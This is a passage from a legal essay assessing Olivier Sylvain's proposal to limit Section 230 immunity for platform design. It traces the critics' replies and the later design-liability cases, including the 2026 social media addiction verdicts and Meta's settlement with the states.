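- It offered the tools to every kind of advertiser. The judges thought this a real difference but not enough of one, because Facebook allegedly promoted the tools to housing advertisers with "success stories" from the property business.

Judge John Owens dissented only on whether the plaintiffs had shown an injury. He pointed out that Vargas had not said whether her friend's extra results were paid advertisements, the only results that used the targeting tools. The disagreement illustrates how hard it is for an individual to prove that she was kept from seeing something.

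Vargas supports Sylvain's analysis of the example much better than it supports his rule. The judges relied on the fact he had stressed, that Facebook made the categories, and they treated inference as development. But they applied Roommates.com and did not ask whether advertising was an ancillary market, whether users benefited or whether Facebook had moderated in good faith. Their case was also easier than his, because the complaint concerned not only inferred ethnicity but also categories such as sex and parenthood, which are themselves protected characteristics. The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, and it held only that the complaint could go forward.

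The reasoning also has a gap, because the judges did not discuss Kozinski's statement that user-set filters would leave a housing site immune, and Facebook's menus look rather like such filters. They might have replied that Kozinski imagined users supplying the criteria, while Facebook supplied both the criteria and the list of people who met them. Goldman, in *Uh-Oh, the Ninth Circuit Is Messing Again With Its Roommates Ruling*, warned that the talk of co-developers opened "a Pandora's box". He has a point, since nearly every large service sorts its users and the judges never quite say which content Facebook helped to develop.

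### Replies to the companion essay

The best-known criticism of Sylvain came in April 2018, when the Knight Institute published three replies to his essay *Discriminatory Designs on User Data*. The essay covers much of the same ground as the article but makes a different proposal, with no explicit bar on reusing data in ancillary markets. Sylvain says courts could let people sue intermediaries that "knowingly or negligently facilitate the distribution of harmful content", rejects strict liability, and suggests that Congress could add an exception for civil rights law. Pozen remarked in his introduction that Sylvain does not go into detail about the standard.

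Keller, a former Google lawyer then at Stanford, explained in *Toward a Clearer Conversation About Platform Liability* (2018) why she doubted that Section 230 is to blame. For example, no law forbade the "Jew hater" advertising category that Facebook's software had generated. Targeting by ethnicity is generally lawful outside housing, employment and perhaps credit. Even in housing, she doubted that Facebook broke the law by offering a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses. Since Facebook already said it prohibited discriminatory housing advertisements, she thought the Section 230 problem "may be largely theoretical".

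Later events answer part of this. The trial court ruled against Vargas partly on Section 230 grounds, and it took her two more years to get that ruling reversed. But neither the Vargas appeal nor the federal settlement decided whether Facebook had violated the Fair Housing Act, so Keller's doubt about the underlying law remains. Her view of personal data also poses a problem for Sylvain's article, although she was not writing about the article. She regards the reuse of people's data as a breach of trust that privacy and consumer protection law should deal with, and notes that Section 230 did not protect Facebook in Fraley. If she is right, Sylvain's bar on immunity would not help users, because those with a claim can already bring it and the bar would not create one for the rest.

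Keller also objected to making immunity depend on whether a service is "neutral" or "passive". Courts cannot agree what the words mean. The European Union's highest court, for example, protected only passive hosts, yet found Google immune for advertisements that it ranked partly by payment. A strict test would discourage moderation by removing immunity from a forum that allows only posts about knitting, or from a network that deletes abusive but lawful posts. The article's proposal can meet this objection because good-faith moderation is a separate route to immunity. The objection is harder to meet for search engines, which exist to rank things and are funded by advertising.

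She preferred to ask what a platform knew, though she did not recommend liability on that basis. Lawyers have long experience with questions of knowledge, and other legal systems have found ways to limit the damage from false complaints. Several countries, including Brazil and India, treat a platform as knowing that some kinds of speech are illegal only once a court has said so. But she doubted that a company learns much about whether content is legal by sorting it, citing the advertisements she saw herself, which were mostly for men's clothing and software engineering jobs.

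James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell Tech, developed that doubt into a general argument in *To Err Is Platform* (2018). Like Wilkinson, he expected platforms that face liability to remove too many legal posts, and he thought immunity made sense when those mistakes would do more harm than the illegal posts that stay up. He thought it didn't matter whether a platform is active or passive, because even a company that sorts its content intensively can lack the information it needs to judge that content. A pornography site, for example, may tag every video by the acts it shows without knowing whether the people in it consented to its release. He asked anyone who wants a narrower immunity to explain how platforms can tell good content from bad "quickly, cheaply, reliably and at scale".

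This is a serious problem for Sylvain's claims about harassment and intimate images. It is a much smaller one for housing advertisements, and Grimmelmann conceded that Facebook's case might be different, since "African American (US)" was an obvious proxy for race. Facebook could fix the problem by recognising that an advertisement was for housing and switching off some of the menus, without interpreting anybody's speech. A mistake would seldom silence anyone, because the advertisement would still run and more people would see it.

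Danielle Citron, a law professor known for her work on online abuse, agreed with Sylvain about design but disagreed about strategy in *Section 230's Challenge to Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (Citron 2018). She asked whether the statute needed to change, since in her view a suit over a discriminatory design attacks the company's own code and does not treat the company as a publisher of someone else's speech. If courts disagreed and the statute did need to change, she opposed adding exceptions one at a time, because she thought Congress would not keep the list up to date. She and Benjamin Wittes had proposed limiting (c)(1) to a service "that takes reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses of its services".

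Their wording supplies the standard of care that Sylvain's rule lacks, and it can require more of a large social network than of a small forum. But Grimmelmann, warning about cost, wanted any exception to be clear enough for an innocent platform to win quickly, and a dispute about what was reasonable usually requires evidence. Citron replied to such worries that employers once predicted liability for sexual harassment would close workplaces or ruin their camaraderie, and it did neither.

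### Where Sylvain and Keller stood later

By 2021 Sylvain had moved closer to his critics. In *Platform Realism*, most of which he wrote before becoming an adviser to the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, he concluded that courts alone were not enough and that Congress should amend the statute. He now wanted companies to be legally required to block or prevent the "amplification or delivery" of content they know to be unlawful. That requirement includes the knowledge standard Keller had discussed and fills the article's gap on amplification.

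Sylvain proposed to judge discriminatory advertising separately, by its results. Reporters and researchers had found that Facebook's advertising still produced disparities by age and sex two years after the 2019 settlement, and he explained that software can reconstruct a protected category from innocuous details even after its developers remove that category. A rule that depends on what a company knew would work badly for such a system, since it may discriminate without anyone at the company noticing. He also objected that judges usually dismiss these cases before discovery, when plaintiffs can obtain a company's internal records, and argued that companies accused of discriminatory advertising should not be able to invoke Section 230 before that stage.

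Sylvain responded to the objection that this would chill lawful speech by arguing that civil rights laws already impose such burdens on other businesses, and that their drafters had weighed the drawbacks. This argument is persuasive for housing and job advertisements. It is less persuasive for the wider duty he proposed, to block unlawful content, because a company may have to decide whether an accusation in someone's post is true.

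Keller pressed that difficulty in *Statement of Daphne Keller* (2026), her March 18 testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee. She defended Section 230 as flawed but better than the alternatives, relying heavily on the cost of litigation. The video sites Veoh and YouTube both defeated very similar copyright claims, which Section 230 does not cover, but YouTube spent more than $100 million on lawyers and Veoh went bankrupt. She also cited a study of cases in which platforms had invoked Section 230. Courts relied on Section 230 as the main ground in only 42% of those cases, and in 28% they found the claims invalid without needing to consider it.

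Keller generally defended the statute but was more accommodating on design. She did not object to limits on how companies collect and use data, which she said generally raise no problem under Section 230 or the First Amendment. Such limits would let Congress deal directly with the reuse of data that troubled Sylvain in 2018. She thought design rules that make platforms promote or demote lawful speech were constitutionally suspect, but Sylvain's 2021 duty concerns unlawful content, so their positions conflict less than they seem to. She left a few features undecided, including autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications. Courts were then considering whether Section 230 covers these features and whether they break any law, and she asked Congress to wait for the courts to decide.

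## Design claims in the courts since 2018 and the article's part in them

Within a week of Keller's testimony, juries had ruled on some of the features she left undecided. On March 24, 2026, jurors in New Mexico found against Meta, and a day later jurors in Los Angeles found against Meta and Google's YouTube. Most people who sue over such features argue that Section 230 does not apply at all, because the company broke a duty that does not depend on its being a publisher. They do not use Sylvain's main argument, that a company loses its immunity by helping to develop unlawful content.

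### Two ways past Section 230

In Barnes v. Yahoo (2009), the Ninth Circuit read (c)(1) to protect a defendant only when it runs an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the information comes from someone else. Roommates.com lost its immunity because some of the information was its own. A plaintiff can also concede that others wrote all the content but argue that the claim does not treat the company as a publisher.

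Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend posted fake Yahoo profiles of her with nude photographs. A Yahoo executive promised to have them removed, but they stayed up. The court rejected Barnes's claim that Yahoo was negligent in leaving the profiles online, because removing material is a publisher's job. It let her sue over the broken promise, because anyone who makes a promise may have to keep it.

In addiction cases, a plaintiff who argues that a company helped develop unlawful content must identify such content, but most of what keeps teenagers on Instagram is lawful. A claim based on a separate duty avoids that problem and has its own standard of care, which Sylvain's rule lacks. He had left product liability aside, but later plaintiffs based most of their design suits on it or on ordinary negligence.

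### Grindr's missing safeguards and Snapchat's speed filter

An early design claim failed in Herrick v. Grindr (2019). Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend impersonated him on the dating app Grindr and invited strangers to visit him for sex. Herrick said that about 1,100 men responded, that many came to his home or workplace, and that Grindr ignored repeated complaints. His lawyers argued that the app was a defective product because it lacked basic ways to exclude an abusive user and its location feature helped direct men to him. The federal appeals court in New York affirmed the dismissal of these claims, reasoning that they depended on what the former boyfriend had posted and on Grindr's failure to police it.

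Lemmon v. Snap (2021) had the opposite outcome. Three young men in Wisconsin died in 2017 when their car left the road at about 113 miles an hour and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of them opened Snapchat's "speed filter", which showed how fast a user was moving. Many users believed Snapchat would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour, and the parents alleged the company knew this.

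The Ninth Circuit held that the parents could sue. It reasoned that anyone who makes a product must take reasonable care that it is safe, and that Snap could have met that duty by changing the filter, without altering or monitoring users' posts. The court also warned that the parents could not blame Snap for publishing other people's messages.

Both suits concerned design, so that alone does not explain why their results differed. They differ in how the harm happened. A driver chasing a reward can crash before anyone sees his picture, whereas the men who came to Herrick's door were answering messages from an impostor.

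Plaintiffs whose facts more closely resemble Herrick's have continued to lose. *Establishing Legal Incentives to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (Sunderland and Jones 2026) describes two such cases. In Doe v. Grindr, four men raped a fifteen-year-old boy they had met through the app, which allegedly matched minors with nearby adults. In Doe v. Snap, a teacher used Snapchat's disappearing messages to groom and abuse a fifteen-year-old student. Courts applied Section 230 in both cases. The Snap case is a particular setback for Sylvain, who had used disappearing messages as an example of design that invites misconduct.

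### Recommendations and advertising tools

Sylvain's own argument has done better where a company's software seems to add something to what users supply. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta over fraudulent Facebook advertisements that used his name and image to promote investments. Meta replied that swindlers had made the advertisements, but Forrest alleged that its advertising software had helped determine their appearance. In Forrest v. Meta (2024), a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue because it was a disputed question of fact whether the software was a neutral tool or contributed to the content. Bouck v. Meta again raised the question of whether Meta's advertising tools alter the material they process in March 2026.

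Forrest resembles Roommates.com and Vargas because the plaintiffs in each case argued that the company had contributed something to the alleged violation. It offers less support for Sylvain's proposed bar on reusing data, because the judge did not ask whether advertising was a secondary market, and a company that reused no personal data could still lose immunity by rewriting a fraudulent advertisement.

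Anderson v. TikTok (2024) went much further. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after attempting a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had recommended a video of it to her. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect it. The judges relied on Moody v. NetChoice, in which the Supreme Court had a few weeks earlier described some choices about what to include in a feed as expression protected by the First Amendment. They suggested that the result might have been different if Nylah had searched for the video herself.

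That decision covers amplification, which Sylvain's 2018 rule handled poorly. But it also helps defendants, since a company whose recommendations are its own speech can raise the First Amendment in its defence. The decision is also hard to reconcile with the statute, which expressly covers providers of tools that "pick" and "choose" content. In M.P. v. Meta (2025), another federal appeals court treated Facebook's recommendation system as ordinary publishing and upheld immunity. The plaintiff, the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting, alleged that Facebook had helped to radicalise the killer.

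### The addiction suits, feature by feature

The suits over social media addiction raised the publisher question and the product question on a very large scale. Families, school districts and states sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. The federal cases went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, and many of the California state cases went to Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles.

In November 2023 Gonzalez Rogers considered each alleged defect separately instead of deciding whether "design" as a whole was immune. She asked whether a company could fix each defect without changing what it published. She found that companies could add better parental controls, stronger age checks and an easier way to delete an account without such a change, so plaintiffs could sue over their absence. She dismissed claims about endless feeds, the lack of default time limits and overnight blocks, and algorithms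 that promote compulsive use, reasoning that fixing these would change how or when the companies published other people's posts.

Kuhl had taken a different view in the state cases a month earlier. She rejected the product liability claims because she did not think the doctrine suited social media, but she let the plaintiffs sue for negligence. In her view, Section 230 did not bar claims about features that allegedly addicted children regardless of which posts they saw. A teenager's claim about infinite scroll could therefore reach a jury in Los Angeles even though the same claim failed in Oakland.

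### The verdicts and settlements of 2026

Kuhl's court held the first trial. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley, or K.G.M. in court papers, said she had been hooked on social media since childhood and that this had worsened her psychological problems. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. As ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) explains, her lawyers concentrated on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to get around Section 230. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

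The companies contested the boundary between design and content throughout the five-week trial. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that their lawyers repeatedly asked whether the evidence intruded on their protection for third-party content. YouTube also argued that it was not a social media platform. After the verdict, Meta told Kuhl that Section 230 entitled it to win outright because the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content, not the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Kuhl refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and both companies appealed in July.

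The state of New Mexico sued Meta, and the jury set a penalty of $375 million. Jurors found that Meta had misled users about the safety of its platforms, as Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* describes. Section 230 is a weaker defence to that sort of claim because the claim concerns the company's own false assurances. The verdict is therefore less informative about liability for design than the smaller one in Los Angeles. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million into a youth mental health fund.

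Meanwhile, the companies had asked the Ninth Circuit to stop some 2,400 suits in the federal litigation, arguing that Section 230 covers even the claim that they failed to warn people about addictive design. Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* that on August 10 the court ruled the appeal premature. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote that the court did not yet have jurisdiction, so it did not decide how far Section 230 reaches. The court also declined to delay the states' trial against Meta.

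That trial opened in Oakland on August 18 and concerned four of the 29 states that had sued together in 2023. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun testifying when the parties settled on August 26. Meta agreed to pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and possibly as much as $17.1 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Ortutay and Chan (2026) report in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that the extra money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar safety measures and paying a matching amount between them.

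The settlement, which needed court approval, also covered features that Gonzalez Rogers had ruled the plaintiffs could not sue over. The table compares her 2023 ruling with terms listed in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

| Feature | Could plaintiffs sue over it under the 2023 ruling? | Meta's undertaking for users under 18 |
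| --- | --- | --- |
| Default time limit | No | Two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit |
| Overnight block | No | Midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the block |
| Algorithmic feed | No | An option to have a feed that is not personalised |
| Parental controls | Yes | Improved tools for supervision |
| Age checks | Yes | Measures to detect minors, and to remove children under 13 |

Meta thus accepted limits that the judge probably would not have ordered on a design claim alone. The states had other claims, including deception and the illegal collection of children's data, and Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought that figure very unlikely. A company at risk of such large penalties may accept terms that the law doesn't require, so the settlement is poor evidence of what Section 230 allows. It does show that Meta considers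 design rules practicable.

No second jury in Los Angeles has taken up the question. Kuhl had begun selecting jurors for a case brought by an 18-year-old from Mississippi, K.D.B., and a 16-year-old, S.J. K.D.B. settled with Meta on October 30, according to MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026). Three days later Snap, the last defendant, settled with both plaintiffs, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*. Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue, and the first school district trials are due in February 2027.

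### Whether design can be separated from content

Goldman thinks the distinction these suits depend on is "illusory". In comments that Platformer quotes, he argues that social media consists of other people's content, and that how a company arranges it is a publisher's editorial decision. If so, the plaintiffs are suing over publishing but calling it design. Mike Masnick, the editor of the technology blog Techdirt, similarly argued that if every post on Instagram were a video of paint drying, nobody would become addicted or sue, even with the same scrolling, autoplay and notifications.

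Platformer answers by reversing the experiment. An Instagram feed would still be full of posts about eating disorders and self-harm, but the user would have to tap a button to see each one, and autoplay and notifications would be off. Fewer people would probably come to harm. The plaintiffs in Los Angeles made a related argument, that the features encourage longer and less deliberate use, and Kuhl had accepted that such features might do harm regardless of the particular posts.

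Masnick is right that the posts are part of the cause, but a harm can have two causes. Section 230 applies only if the claim treats the company as the publisher of someone else's information. A better test, from Lemmon, is what the company would have to change. If Instagram stopped sending notifications at night, every post would still be available. A law that made bookshops close at midnight would not treat them as if they had written the books they sell, so Gonzalez Rogers's ruling on overnight blocks seems too generous to the companies.

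Goldman's objection is much stronger against claims about recommendations. A company that must change how it recommends posts will show people different posts, and a jury may find it hard to condemn an algorithm without condemning what it recommended. Platformer, which welcomed the verdicts, also says courts should be very sceptical of limits on which lawful posts a platform may recommend.

Design liability can also threaten features that protect people. New Mexico argued that Meta had endangered children by offering Instagram users end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company from reading their messages. Platformer considered this a minor part of the case but the most alarming one. Meta announced the same month that it would drop end-to-end encryption from Instagram messages. Sylvain's complaint about disappearing messages raises a similar difficulty, since people have honest reasons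 to avoid a permanent record of what they say.

### How much the cases owe to the article

Sylvain proposed design liability before the courts decided Lemmon, Anderson and Forrest, but none of those holdings rests on his article. Herrick's lawyers were already calling Grindr a defective product when they sued in 2017, the year before the article came out. The court in Lemmon worked from its own precedents, above all Barnes, and from a manufacturer's duty of care. Anderson depended on a Supreme Court decision from 2024, and Forrest on the long-standing rule about neutral tools. A citation in a brief or a footnote would show that a lawyer or judge had read the article, but not that it had changed a result.

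The article shares some reasoning with the design cases. Sylvain wrote in his introduction that online companies use techniques that "keep users yearning for more", and a nearby footnote cites a newspaper report comparing Facebook's effect on the brain with cocaine's. He had noticed the problem that later reached the Los Angeles jury, but he did not propose a legal claim for it, and his tests concern unlawful content and the reuse of data. The advertising cases resemble his argument most closely. He also worked as a consultant in one of the housing suits that Facebook settled in 2019, which is a more direct connection to litigation than anything in the addiction cases.

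The reformers Sunderland and Jones treat Sylvain as part of a wider movement, naming him with Citron among the scholars who have documented how courts turned a targeted protection for speech into a sweeping corporate immunity. They do not single out *Intermediary Design Duties*. Citron's argument that a suit over a company's own code may fall outside Section 230 is closer than Sylvain's to what happened in *Lemmon*.

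Sylvain returned to the subject in a 2026 book, *Reclaiming the Internet*. A few days after the March verdicts, Hendrix (2026) introduced an interview with him in *Olivier Sylvain Wants to Reclaim the Internet from Big Tech*. According to Hendrix, Sylvain welcomed the verdicts as consistent with the kind of thinking he believes will improve the internet. The verdicts fit his long-held view that companies should answer for what they build, although the Los Angeles jury based its decision on negligence law, which his article had not tried to apply.
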